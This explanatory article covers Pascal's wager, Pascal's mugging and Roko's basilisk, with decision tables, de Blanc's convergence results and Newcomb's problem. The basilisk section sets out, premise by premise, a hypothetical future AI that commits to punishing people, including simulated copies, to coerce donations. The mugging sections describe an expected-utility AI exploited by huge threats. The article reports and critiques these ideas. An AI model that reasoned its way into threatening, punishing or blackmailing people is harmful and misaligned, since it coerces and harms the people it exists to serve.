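# Pascal's wager arguments in the AI risk debate: threats of unverifiable punishment for disbelief

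## What is a wager argument, and what does it need in order to work?

A wager argument is an argument that people should believe or do something, whatever the evidence, because of what might happen to them if they refuse. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal (1623–1662) wrote the best-known example, which concerns belief in God. Two later versions come up in debates about artificial intelligence. In Pascal's mugging, a name the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined in 2007, a stranger asks for a small payment and backs the request with a promise or threat of something enormous but finite. In Roko's basilisk, which appeared on an internet forum in 2010, a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help create it. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, an article about the episode, examines how the basilisk draws on older religious arguments.

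### Credences, utilities and the decision table

A credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome. A decision table has one row for each available act and one column for each way the world might be, with a utility in every cell. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities in its row, each multiplied by the credence for its column. On the standard theory of rational choice, a person should choose the act with the highest expected utility.

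Hájek and Jackson illustrate this in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* with a small bet on a fair coin. The bet pays 10 dollars if the coin lands heads and costs 1 dollar if it lands tails.

| | Heads (credence 0.5) | Tails (credence 0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bet | 10 | −1 | 4.5 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top row comes to (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5, which is more than 0, so one should take the bet, assuming that the person values every dollar equally and that taking the bet does not affect the coin. The calculation gives a reason to bet on heads, but no reason to think that the coin will land heads. Someone who thinks tails is just as likely can accept it without inconsistency.

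Sometimes a person can choose using utilities alone, without assigning any credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* gives the example of a bet on a magician's coin. The bettor knows nothing about the coin, which might be fair, two-headed or biased to any degree. A correct guess wins 1 dollar, and anyone who bets on heads gets an extra dollar regardless. Betting on heads therefore pays 2 dollars if the coin lands heads and 1 dollar if it lands tails, while betting on tails pays nothing if it lands heads and 1 dollar if it lands tails. The worst result of betting on heads is as good as the best result of betting on tails, and betting on heads is strictly better if the coin lands heads. Philosophers call this relation superdominance.

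### The arguments in Pascal's text

In *Pensées*, Pascal starts from the claim that reason cannot settle whether God exists. He adds that nobody can avoid betting on the question ("you must wager"), because someone who never chooses has, in practice, bet against God's existence. The passage is three or four pages long and comes from notes that Pascal never turned into a book. The philosopher Ian Hacking described the manuscript as two pieces of paper with handwriting going in all directions, full of erasures and afterthoughts, which helps explain why scholars still argue over parts of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies four arguments in the passage, only one of which is usually called "Pascal's wager".

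**Superdominance.** Pascal's opening move has the same shape as the magician's coin. "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing."

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | Everything is won | Life goes on as before |
| Wager against God | Misery | Life goes on as before |

If this table were right, wagering for God could never turn out worse than wagering against, and might turn out far better. But Pascal imagines an opponent who objects that he may be wagering too much, and the objection is fair. Someone who gives up worldly pleasures for a God who does not exist has lost those pleasures, so the two cells on the right are not equal and wagering for God is no longer superdominant.

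**Even odds.** Pascal answers by treating what the bettor gives up as a stake. Suppose the bettor stakes one life on a one-half chance of winning. If the prize is two lives, the bettor stands to gain one or lose one, so the expected utility is (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × −1) = 0, and it makes no difference whether one plays. If the prize is three lives, the expected utility is (1/2 × 2) + (1/2 × −1) = 1/2, and one should play. Pascal likewise wrote that with two lives to win you "might" wager, and with three you would have to. The actual prize is an eternity of happy life, which makes the case for playing stronger still. The weak point is the assumption of a one-half chance, which Hacking called a monstrous premise. It is hard to see how ignorance alone could justify it, since a lottery ticket also either wins or loses, but its chance of winning isn't one half.

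**Any positive probability.** Pascal then sees that the probability need not be one half. If the reward for wagering is infinite, any credence above zero is enough to favor wagering, provided it is not infinitely small. This is the argument people usually mean by "Pascal's wager". In the table, p is the credence that God exists, and f1, f2 and f3 are any finite numbers.

| | God exists (credence p) | God does not exist (credence 1 − p) |
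|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f1 |
| Wager against God | f2 | f3 |

The calculation uses two rules for infinity: adding a finite number to it leaves it infinite, and so does multiplying it by a positive number. The expected utilities are then

- wagering for God: p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f1 = ∞
- wagering against God: p × f2 + (1 − p) × f3 = some finite number

Since infinity exceeds every finite number, one should wager for God. The size of p has dropped out. A person who gives God's existence a credence of 1 in 10 and a person who gives it 1 in 10 billion get exactly the same answer, and so do the contented atheist and the miserable one, because the values of f1 and f3 no longer matter either. Hájek and Jackson call this the swamping effect of infinity. (Pascal does not hold on to the point very firmly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* complain that he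 soon lapses back into assuming a fixed probability.)

The infinity in this table is a reward, whereas later versions mostly use punishments. Commentators disagree about how large Pascal thought the punishment was. Some read his "misery" as infinite damnation, but he also wrote that God's justice towards the outcast is "less vast" than his mercy towards the elect, which suggests something finite. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* includes both an infinite punishment and an infinite reward in the table. The arithmetic needs only one of them, so a threat can be enough without a promised reward. If we remove heaven, so that the believer can expect only finite things, and replace f2 with −∞, wagering against God has an expected utility of p × (−∞) + (1 − p) × f3 = −∞, which is worse than any finite prospect.

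Near the end of his argument, Pascal also claims that believers come out ahead even before death. He says they will be honest, humble, generous and good friends, and will hardly miss the pleasures they have given up. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with made-up numbers: if there is no God, the believer gets 250 units of earthly happiness and the unbeliever 200. On those figures, wagering for God is better whether or not God exists, so the probability one assigns to God's existence doesn't matter. But the figures could easily be reversed for a cheerful hedonist and a miserable puritan. This is also the only part of Pascal's case that people can check, by looking at how believers and unbelievers live. The victim of Pascal's mugging gets no comparable benefit and simply loses a wallet if the mugger was lying.

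### A reason to believe that is not evidence

Anselm, Aquinas and Descartes argued that God exists. Pascal concluded that one ought to believe that God exists, and he told the doubter to seek conviction "not by increase of proofs of God" but by changing how he lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatic Arguments and Belief in God* distinguishes having reason to think a proposition true from having reason to bring oneself to believe it. The first kind of reason is evidential and the second is prudential, which an essay published by Internet Infidels defines as a reason to think that believing would be beneficial. If someone offers a person 1,000 dollars to believe that the sky is green, the money is an excellent prudential reason to believe it but is not evidence that the sky is green.

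Pascal's infinite reward is slightly more complicated than the 1,000-dollar bribe, because heaven is a reward only if God exists, while the bribe pays out whether or not the sky is green. The same encyclopedia entry calls arguments like Pascal's "truth-dependent" for this reason, and the calculation has to include a credence that God exists. This can make a wager argument look more like an appeal to evidence than it is, because the formula includes the probability of the claim even though the person making the argument has done nothing to raise it.

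The expected utility rule is for choosing acts, and believing does not seem to be an act that people can perform on demand, which is why an offer of 1,000 dollars to believe something would fail. Pascal's imaginary opponent accepts the reasoning but says he still cannot believe. Pascal answers that the opponent should take holy water, have masses said and generally behave as believers do, and that belief will follow. So "wagering for God" may mean believing, or it may mean acting in a way that is likely to lead to belief. Hájek and Jackson distinguish a doxastic wager (one believes) from an acceptance wager (one acts as if God exists, or makes a religious commitment). In either case, Pascal has in mind a way of life that continues until death.

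Reading the wager as a recommendation to act removes the worry about choosing beliefs, but the action might not produce belief. If only real believers go to heaven, going to mass helps only insofar as it makes someone believe. *Pascal's Wager* (2011), a handout for a Harvard philosophy course, avoids this problem by applying the argument to children's beliefs instead. Parents can decide to raise their children as believers, which plainly makes belief more likely, and if the children's infinite happiness is at stake, the same table applies. The handout calls this conclusion just as disturbing as the original, at least for parents who are not religious. The need to produce belief mostly disappears in the versions involving a mugger or an AI, because a doubter can hand over a wallet or give money to a research project without believing anything new.

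### Four parts

Hájek and Jackson, like the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, set out Pascal's argument with three premises: the table of utilities, a credence above zero and the rule to maximise expected utility. For comparing Pascal with his successors it helps to split the table in two, because whether a punisher exists is one question and whom it would punish is another. That leaves four parts, and every later version has them:

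1. **A threat hypothesis.** Some agent exists, or will exist, and will punish those who doubt or do not help.
2. **A stake that depends on belief or help.** The stake is the size of the reward or punishment. (Pascal uses the word for what the bettor puts down; here it means what the bettor might win or suffer.) It must be vast, and it must fall differently on those who comply and those who refuse.
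3. **A credence above zero.** The doubter need not find the threat hypothesis likely, or even plausible, so long as he cannot rule it out.
4. **The rule to maximise expected utility.** Without it, nothing follows from the table.

The argument fails if any one of these is missing. If God saved everybody, both rows would contain the same infinity, and the reward would be no reason to believe. If p is exactly 0, then by the usual convention 0 × ∞ = 0, and the finite numbers in the right-hand column decide the matter, possibly in favour of unbelief. A person who ignores remote chances can agree with every figure in the table and still decline the wager. Critics of Pascal have criticised each part, and have also asked what happens when there are several rival punishers.

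Nothing on the list is specifically religious. In Philosophy Now's *Pascals Artificial Intelligence Wager*, the philosopher Derek Leben calls several standard objections to Pascal "extremely effective", but still uses the wager's structure in an argument about AI. The stake does not strictly have to be infinite either, since a large enough finite stake will outweigh any particular doubter's doubt.

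Threats differ from other arguments that rely on a remote catastrophe. In the 1970s the philosopher Stephen Stich criticised the argument that all recombinant DNA research should be banned because it might, however improbably, create a bacterium that would wipe out humanity. Like Pascal's, this argument draws a conclusion about what to do from a huge stake and a tiny credence, and commentators often class the two together. But the bacterium would kill everyone, including those who had believed in the danger and supported the ban, and biologists could do experiments to find out how likely such an organism was to arise.

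### When a punishment is unverifiable

No such experiments are possible for the threats in wager arguments. Pascal's punishment falls after death, and others fall in the far future or outside the observable world. These punishments are unverifiable in the sense that the doubter can see nothing beforehand that would distinguish a true threat from a false one.

One can put this in terms of probability. An observation should change a person's credence only if it is more likely on one hypothesis than on the other. Written with odds, the rule is:

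odds after the observation = odds before × (probability of the observation if the threat is true ÷ its probability if the threat is false)

If the world would look the same to the living whether or not there is a God who punishes unbelievers after death, then whatever they observe is equally probable either way, and the likelihood ratio is 1. Someone who starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the threat is real will still have odds of 1 to 1,000 after a lifetime of watching.

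Pascal did not think religion was quite like this, because he believed there was evidence of a sort. When his opponent asks whether there is any way to see the faces of the cards, he replies that there is Scripture "and the rest", and in a nearby note he describes himself as "seeing too much to deny and too little to be sure". But the wager does not use this evidence, and is meant for people whom it has failed to convince.

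Fire insurance also involves paying now to guard against something that will probably never happen, but the numbers behind it don't depend on the insurer's sales pitch. Suppose a house worth 300,000 dollars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down in any given year. The expected loss is 1/1,000 × 300,000 = 300 dollars a year. An owner might sensibly pay somewhat more than that for insurance, since losing the house would be ruinous. The risk is estimated by counting fires in similar houses, and the loss from what it costs to rebuild. Both estimates can be corrected. If it turns out that only 1 house in 2,000 burns down each year, the expected loss falls to 150 dollars, and a policy at 350 dollars starts to look like a poor deal.

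In a wager argument, the person making the argument names both the risk and the loss. If the loss is infinite, correcting the risk does not help, because half of infinity is still infinity. For a finite example, suppose a stranger announces a 1 in 1,000 chance that anyone who refuses to pay him will suffer a loss worth 300 million dollars at some time after death. The expected loss is 300,000 dollars, calculated the same way as for the house. But there are no past cases from which to estimate the risk and no rebuilding costs from which to estimate the loss, and the stranger could just as easily have said 300 billion.

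## How does Pascal's mugging make the argument with finite numbers?

Pascal's table depends on an infinite reward, and a critic can object that no outcome is infinitely good, or that one cannot multiply infinity by a probability and get anything meaningful. Pascal's mugging removes the infinity. In the original version, by Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger asks for five dollars. If he doesn't get the money, he says, he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. (The Matrix is the simulated world of the 1999 film. The stranger is claiming that our world is a computer simulation too, and that he can use a far more powerful computer outside it.)

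Unlike Pascal's God, the mugger punishes other people for the victim's refusal, so the threat works only on someone who cares about strangers.

### A very large number with a short name

The number of victims is written in up-arrow notation, which the computer scientist Donald Knuth devised. One arrow means ordinary exponentiation, and each further arrow means repeating the operation before it:

- 3^3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27
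- 3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987
- 3^^^3 = 3^^(3^^3) = 3^^7,625,597,484,987

Two arrows mean a tower of exponents, and the number on the right gives its height. 3^^4 is a tower of four threes, which comes to 3^7,625,597,484,987. That number has about 3.6 trillion digits, whereas the number of atoms in the known universe, roughly 10^80, has 81. The mugger's number has four arrows, and even with three, 3^^^3 is a tower of threes more than seven trillion layers high.

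A short computer program could calculate a number this large, given unlimited time and memory. The argument depends on the gap between the number's size and the length of its description.

### Why the stake outgrows the prior

A prior is the credence a person gives to a claim before seeing a particular piece of evidence. To set a prior for the mugger's claim, Yudkowsky considers Solomonoff induction, the standard way of making Occam's razor exact. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program that generates observations, and measures the hypothesis's complexity by the length of the shortest such program in bits (ones and zeros). A hypothesis that takes n bits to describe gets a prior of about 1 in 2^n, so each extra bit halves the prior.

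This rule is strict by everyday standards. In a later essay, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky gives the example of a hypothesis that takes 20 bits to describe, so its prior is about 1 in 1,048,576. Raising it to roughly even odds would take evidence a million times more likely if the hypothesis were true than if it were false.

The mugger's claim fares much worse than that. "Magic powers" is a short phrase in English, but a program would have to spell out the laws of the outside world, the computer there, the mugger's connection to it and his reasons for wanting five dollars. Yudkowsky accepts that this makes the claim's prior probability exponentially smaller than one might naively think. But the rule counts only the program's length, not its running time or memory use. A program that describes a mugger who can kill one simulated person needs only a few more bits to describe one who can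 kill 3^^^^3.

Suppose, for illustration, that it takes a million bits to describe the mugger, his powers and his intention to kill one person, and 50 more bits to replace "one" with a larger number.

| People threatened | Length of description | Prior | Expected deaths (people × prior) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 bits | about 10^−301,030 | about 10^−301,030 |
| 10^100 | 1,000,050 bits | about 10^−301,045 | about 10^−300,945 |
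| 3^^4 | 1,000,050 bits | about 10^−301,045 | a number with about 3.6 trillion digits |

The extra 50 bits divide the prior by about a quadrillion, which makes no visible difference in the last row. Doubling or tripling the million bits wouldn't either. Yudkowsky gives the example of a fraction written as a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters and then a 1. Multiplying that fraction by 3^^^^3, he writes, gives "pretty much 3^^^^3".

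The second row matters because an astronomically large number is not enough. *Pascal's Muggle* compares a googol (10^100) with a googolplex (10 to the power of a googol). If a mugger talks about a googol lives, a sceptic can reasonably reply that a world run by wizards takes more than about 332 bits to describe, which puts its prior below 1 in a googol. To answer a googolplex in the same way, the sceptic would have to say that the description takes something like a googol bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Because the prior falls exponentially with the length of the description, the stake has to come from at least two rounds of exponentiation to outweigh it.

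The finite stake also weakens a familiar reply to Pascal. Yudkowsky thinks the original wager is "easily dealt with" by pointing to other possible gods, such as one who admits only atheists to heaven. In his view, the infinite rewards on both sides are the same size, so one can argue that they cancel. Finite stakes cancel only if the probabilities match exactly. If refusing to pay makes the deaths more likely than paying does, even by 1 part in 10^1,000,000, multiplying that difference by 3^^4 still gives a number with trillions of digits.

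### Bostrom's dialogue

In *Pascal's mugging*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a three-page dialogue with Pascal as the victim. This mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers a bargain. If Pascal hands over his wallet, which contains 10 livres, the mugger promises to bring double the money to his house the next day. Pascal refuses, even when the mugger raises the offer to ten times the money.

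The mugger then asks how likely Pascal thinks it is that he will keep his promise. Pascal says perhaps 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents of the wallet, or 20,000 livres. At those odds, the offer has an expected value of 20 livres, twice the 10 livres Pascal would give up.

Pascal replies that he gave the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping a promise of 100 livres. He thinks the mugger is much less likely to deliver 20,000, because he doubts that the man has that much money. His credence falls as the offer rises, and if it falls fast enough, the mugger gains nothing by offering more.

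So the mugger stops offering money. He claims to be an "Operator of the Seventh Dimension" with magical powers that can provide any finite amount of happiness. Pascal has already admitted that he values happy days without limit, counts 2,000 of them as exactly twice as good as 1,000, and is not averse to risk. He puts the chance that the mugger has these powers at 1 in a quadrillion (10^15). When asked, he puts the chance that the mugger has them and will also use them to keep any promise he makes that night at 1 in 10 quadrillion.

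That answer costs him his wallet. He has now given a single probability that covers every possible promise, before hearing which one the mugger will make. The two agree that 10 livres are worth one happy day, and the rest is arithmetic:

- For a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days, the expected gain is (1 ÷ 10 quadrillion) × 10 quadrillion − 1 = 0 days. Pascal has no reason to accept or refuse.
- For a promise of 1,000 quadrillion happy days, it is (1 ÷ 10 quadrillion) × 1,000 quadrillion − 1 = 99 days.

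The mugger makes the second offer. If Pascal had said 1 in 10 quintillion instead, the mugger could have promised a thousand times more. Pascal admits he can see no flaw in the mathematics. He says he has been having doubts about infinite values, but the mugger assures him that his own powers are finite, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

Bostrom's mugger promises happiness and Yudkowsky's threatens deaths, but the calculation is the same with the signs reversed. The more important difference is how each mugger stops the victim's credence from falling as the stake rises. In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal agrees to a fixed credence. A more careful victim could say that his credence in a promise of N happy days is always below 1 in N, so no offer would be worth taking. Yudkowsky thinks the simplicity prior prevents a consistent reasoner from saying this about every N, because some enormous numbers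 have very short descriptions. He also thinks Bostrom's figures are too small to show the problem. One thousand quadrillion is only 10^18, and in *Pascal's Muggle* he says he would happily give a random person less than a 1 in 10^18 chance of having such powers.

### When the expected utilities have no value

An agent with a simplicity prior gives some credence to every threat hypothesis that a program can describe, whether or not anyone has made the threat. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over all these hypotheses, of each one's probability times the act's utility if it is true. An infinite sum can have a finite value only if its terms shrink towards zero. If the nth hypothesis has probability 1/2^n and utility n, the terms shrink and the sum is 2. If the utility is 3^n instead, the terms are 1.5, 2.25, 3.375 and so on, and the sum grows without limit.

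The mathematician Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that for a large class of agents the sum never does. In his model the agent picks an input, the environment returns an output, and both are whole numbers. The agent knows the outputs for a finite set of inputs it has already tried. His main assumptions are:

1. The agent gives a positive probability to every computable rule for the environment that fits what it has seen so far.
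2. These probabilities don't fall too fast. Some program, given a hypothesis's place in a list of all programs, can calculate a positive number that the hypothesis's probability never falls below.
3. The agent's utility function is unbounded, and its size stays above some computable function that is itself unbounded.

These assumptions imply that the expected utility of every untried input is undefined. The proof uses a relative of the Busy Beaver numbers, a sequence that grows faster than any computable function, meaning any function a program can calculate. De Blanc goes down the list of programs and, at each point, records the largest output that any program so far gives for the untried input, ignoring programs that never finish. This record overtakes every computable function infinitely often. By assumption 2, the probabilities can shrink no faster than some computable function does.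 De Blanc then constructs hypotheses that agree with everything the agent has observed and assign the untried input a utility at least as large as the record. For infinitely many of them, probability times utility is 1 or more in size, so the terms don't shrink to zero and the sum cannot converge.

The theorem applies even to unbounded utility functions that grow slowly. Someone who values people logarithmically, so that each tenfold increase in their number adds the same amount of value, still has an unbounded, computable utility function. De Blanc concludes that the only computable utility functions that always give convergent expected utilities are bounded ones.

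This is worse for the victim than losing five dollars, as Yudkowsky remarks in *Pascal's Muggle*, but it doesn't help the mugger. If paying and refusing both have undefined expected utilities, the rule to maximise expected utility recommends neither, and it would have failed in the same way if the mugger had never made the threat.

De Blanc's second paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), extended the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and follows a policy. It assumes that the agent's utility function depends on its whole sequence of perceptions, which de Blanc calls perhaps the most questionable assumption in the paper. He compares it to supposing that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends and not about the family and friends themselves. The theorem doesn't settle whether expected utilities converge for an agent that cares about the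 world directly. De Blanc lists other ways to avoid the result: an uncomputable utility function, a smaller set of hypotheses or, most simply, bounded utility.

*A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, an attempted refutation on the forum LessWrong, shows how much de Blanc's result depends on the first assumption. It uses a list of possible worlds in which the nth has probability 3/4^n and utility of at most 2^n. The expected utility is then at most 3, even though utility is unbounded. Commenters pointed out that de Blanc's agent can't choose which worlds to consider. It must give some probability to every computable rule that fits its observations, including rules under which the world behaves normally until the agent's next act and then changes drastically for the worse. The result wouldn't apply to an agent that could give those rules a probability of zero.

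One of the commenters also warned that it is easy to "oversell" the theorem because of its second assumption, which requires a minimum probability for each program on the list before the agent knows whether that program ever finishes and so describes a possible world. Another commenter suggested dividing each hypothesis's probability by the utility it involves. The sum would then converge, but no program can calculate a minimum for probabilities like these, so the theorem does not cover them. The leverage penalty is a similar proposal, which lowers a hypothesis's prior in proportion to the number of people one could affect if it were true. De Blanc's result is therefore an argument against combining unbounded utility with a prior that depends only on simplicity, and it leaves open whether a reasonable prior should also depend on the stake.

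Researchers who work on idealised agents of this kind still have to restrict the utility function. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalises AIXI, a theoretical agent that combines Solomonoff's prior with expected utility. The paper requires utility to be continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future can make only a small difference to the total. Without such a condition, there may be no best policy. In the paper's example, the agent should eventually take a certain action, but it always does better by waiting one more step. Continuity also rules out de Blanc's problem, because every continuous function on the paper's space of histories is bounded.

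### A problem in designing an AI

Yudkowsky did not think anyone should pay. He wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of "rationality" than give the mugger five dollars because it seemed rational. He had discussed a variant of the problem with de Blanc and two others in 2006 and found no satisfactory answer. He asked any analytic philosophers reading his blog for one.

Yudkowsky was worried about how an AI would respond to the mugger. A person would dismiss the threat without needing to know which step of the argument is wrong. But suppose an AI used a workable approximation of Solomonoff induction and calculated every probability, however small. It would have no separate common sense to check its instructions and reject a silly result. As Yudkowsky puts it, "An AI is its code". If a philosopher tried the mugging on it as a joke, the tiny chance of 3^^^^3 deaths could outweigh everything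 else in its calculations, including the fate of the Earth.

The obvious remedy is to program the human reaction into the machine, but that requires knowing what the reaction is. Yudkowsky suggests that people may resist arguments that anyone could use to exploit them, dislike plans that lose in the most likely case, or ignore very small probabilities altogether. He also considers penalising hypotheses that need a lot of computing time or memory. This would lead the machine to reject the mugger's claim, but also much of astronomy, since a universe in which the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop takes far less computation than one with real galaxies.

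*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a version in which the AI cares only about the number of paperclips in the universe. Someone claims to control an infinite universe and threatens to eradicate paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the AI hands over a few resources. According to the paper, a probability as small as 1 in a trillion would be enough for the AI to give in. The paper adds that the AI might want to change its utility function so that giving in no longer maximised utility. But it also says that such changes help the AI by influencing other agents, who must be able to see at least part of the new utility function, so the change wouldn't deter a mugger who didn't know about it.

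Unlike Yudkowsky's imaginary program, today's language models learn from human writing, and they seem to pick up some human habits about risk. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found that they show some of the same biases as people in risky choices. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) tested 28 models on the St. Petersburg game, in which the possible prize has no upper limit and the expected winnings are infinite. Someone who considered only expected winnings would pay any price to play. The models could give cautious, human-like answers, but the study found that they can do so without the decision mechanisms that people use. A model that refuses to pay the mugger might therefore agree if the request were worded differently.

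Developers can also write the refusal into an agent's instructions. For an experiment on threats, *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) used a prompt that tells a model to maximise expected utility but never to give in to threats that are silly or not credible. The prompt lists impossible threats among those to ignore, and threats whose risks are "too high to ignore" among those to give in to. A threat to kill 3^^^^3 people fits both categories, because common sense suggests it is impossible, but its risk is too high to ignore when calculated as expected utility.

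## How does Roko's basilisk conclude that a future AI will punish those who did not help it?

A user named Roko posted the basilisk argument in July 2010 on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky had founded the year before. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger makes his threat in person, but the AI in Roko's argument does not exist yet and has sent nobody a message. By the time it could punish people for not helping to create it, they would already have made their choice. The threat could influence them only if they predicted it, and LessWrong users call this kind of threat acausal blackmail.

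According to LessWrong's own entry, *Roko's basilisk*, most users rejected the argument, mainly because an AI that already existed would gain nothing by punishing people for the past. Two older puzzles about choice help explain why anyone thought the threat might be credible.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the first puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis of it in 1969. A player sees two boxes, an open one containing 1,000 dollars and a closed one containing either 1 million dollars or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the closed one. Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record guessed what the player would do, and put the million in the closed box only if it expected the player to take only that box.

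| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Under causal decision theory, an act's value depends only on what it can cause, and nothing the player does now can change what is in the closed box. If m is the player's credence that the closed box contains the million dollars, taking only that box is worth m × 1,000,000 dollars, and taking both is worth m × 1,000,000 + 1,000 dollars. Taking both is therefore worth 1,000 dollars more, whatever m is.

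The other way to calculate is to treat the choice as a sign of what the predictor expected. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make:

- taking one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars
- taking both: (0.99 × 1,000) + (0.01 × 1,001,000) = 11,000 dollars

On this calculation, taking one box is better whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, which is barely better than chance.

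Nozick found that almost everyone thought the answer to Newcomb's problem was obvious, but that people split nearly evenly over what it was. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one.

The predictor studied the player beforehand, so no signal has to travel back in time. The player's way of reasoning explains both the prediction and the later choice, so someone whose reasoning leads them to take only one box will usually find a million dollars in it.

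### Playing against a copy

The second puzzle is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. In LessWrong's version, the payoffs are in dollars, with the first player's given first:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10, 10 | 0, 15 |
| Defect | 15, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does ($15 rather than $10 if the other cooperates, and $1 rather than $0 if the other defects). Two players who follow causal decision theory therefore both defect and get $1 each, when they could have had $10 each by cooperating.

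Now suppose the other player is an exact copy, running the same program on the same information. Both will make the same move, so the only possible results are 10 dollars each or 1 dollar each. Under causal decision theory, a player should still defect, because neither player's move causes the other's. Under logical decision theories, a player should cooperate, because those theories also take into account that the two moves will match.

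Yudkowsky proposed one of these theories, timeless decision theory. Roughly, an agent that follows this theory chooses as though it were determining what its decision procedure does everywhere the procedure runs, including in copies of the agent and accurate predictions of it. The cryptographer Wei Dai later developed updateless decision theory. In its most popular version, an agent chooses a policy, which is a plan for how to respond to each thing it might observe, and then sticks to it.

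Timeless and updateless decision theory are both unfinished. *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, a site long critical of LessWrong, points out that Yudkowsky's 120-page paper on timeless decision theory puts off the formal statement of the theory. According to LessWrong, nobody has fully formalised the updateless version. Two players who use timeless decision theory can cooperate only if each knows that the other uses it and knows that the other knows. Strangers can't take this for granted as exact copies can.

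### Alice and Bob

Agents that can cooperate across time might also be able to threaten each other across time. LessWrong explains Roko's idea with an earlier agent, Alice, and a later one, Bob. Bob doesn't exist yet, but Alice has read his source code and is certain someone will eventually run it. The code makes Bob do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't.

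Suppose, for example, that Bob wants 100 dollars, and that punishing Alice would cost him 10 dollars and be as bad for her as losing 10,000 dollars.

| Bob's policy | What Alice does after reading it | Alice's result | Bob's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish Alice if she left nothing | Leaves the money | −100 | +100 |
| Never punish | Keeps the money | 0 | 0 |

If Bob follows causal decision theory, the threat fails. By the time he exists, the money is either there or not, and spending 10 dollars on punishment won't change that. He will never punish Alice, and she can see this in his code, so she keeps her money.

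If Bob follows a logical decision theory, he might reason differently. Alice has an accurate model of him, so she will already have predicted whatever he decides about punishment. The policy of punishing earns him 100 dollars, and since Alice pays, he never has to spend the 10.

This is Newcomb's problem with the human, Alice, as the predictor. She "fills the box" for Bob, the AI, only if she expects him to punish her for leaving it empty. Like the player who gives up the 1,000 dollars, Bob has to be willing to accept a small loss later to have received a larger gain earlier.

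Alice doesn't need to be certain that Bob will exist. If her credence that he will is p, leaving the money is worthwhile when p × 10,000 is more than 100, or when p is above 1 in 100. If the punishment were as bad as losing 10 billion dollars, a credence just above 1 in 100 million would be enough. With a large enough punishment, the case for leaving the money becomes a wager argument.

### The post of 23 July 2010

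Roko's post was titled "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". The day before, he had written about how hard it was for people to give everything they could to preventing AI disasters without neglecting those they loved. According to RationalWiki, which reproduces parts of the deleted post, some donors' partners had threatened to leave them over the money they gave away. Roko was writing for people who already thought they ought to give more and knew the forum's jargon.

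One can set out the argument about punishment in seven premises:

1. People will one day build an AI powerful enough to run the world, and it will have good values. Roko had in mind Yudkowsky's proposal that such an AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.
2. The AI would want to have existed sooner. More than 150,000 people die every day, and it could have saved many of them.
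3. It would be willing to harm a few people badly to prevent greater harm to many.
4. It would follow a logical decision theory. Like Bob, it would choose its policy on punishment partly because of how people who predicted that policy would react.
5. Some people alive today are in Alice's position. They know about the danger from AI and have thought about what such an AI might do.
6. The AI could punish these people, if necessary by creating simulated copies of them, and they care now about what would happen to the copies.
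7. Fear of the punishment would make them give more money, and the AI would arrive sooner or be more likely to arrive at all.

Roko concluded that the AI might have committed itself to punishing everyone who knew about existential risks (dangers to humanity's survival) but did not give all their disposable income to reducing them. He called this an "ominous possibility", whereas in the popular version the AI certainly will punish people. He admitted that the punishment would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

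Giving more out of fear would not necessarily make a donor safe. Roko thought people who reasoned this way would be even more likely targets because, according to LessWrong, they had a better chance of simulating the AI's source code in their heads, as Alice does with Bob's. His proposed escape relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. A donor would firmly resolve to give away any lottery winnings, then buy a ticket. The ticket would win in some branch, and Roko suggested that this would count as keeping the donor's side of the bargain.

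Freethought Blogs' *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) counts at least four premises that hardly anyone outside LessWrong would recognise. RationalWiki adds that a long chain of conditions can make a story more convincing while making it less probable. If the seven premises above were independent and each had an even chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be (1/2)^7, or 1 in 128. That would be a good reason not to believe the conclusion, but a large enough stake could still outweigh the low probability.

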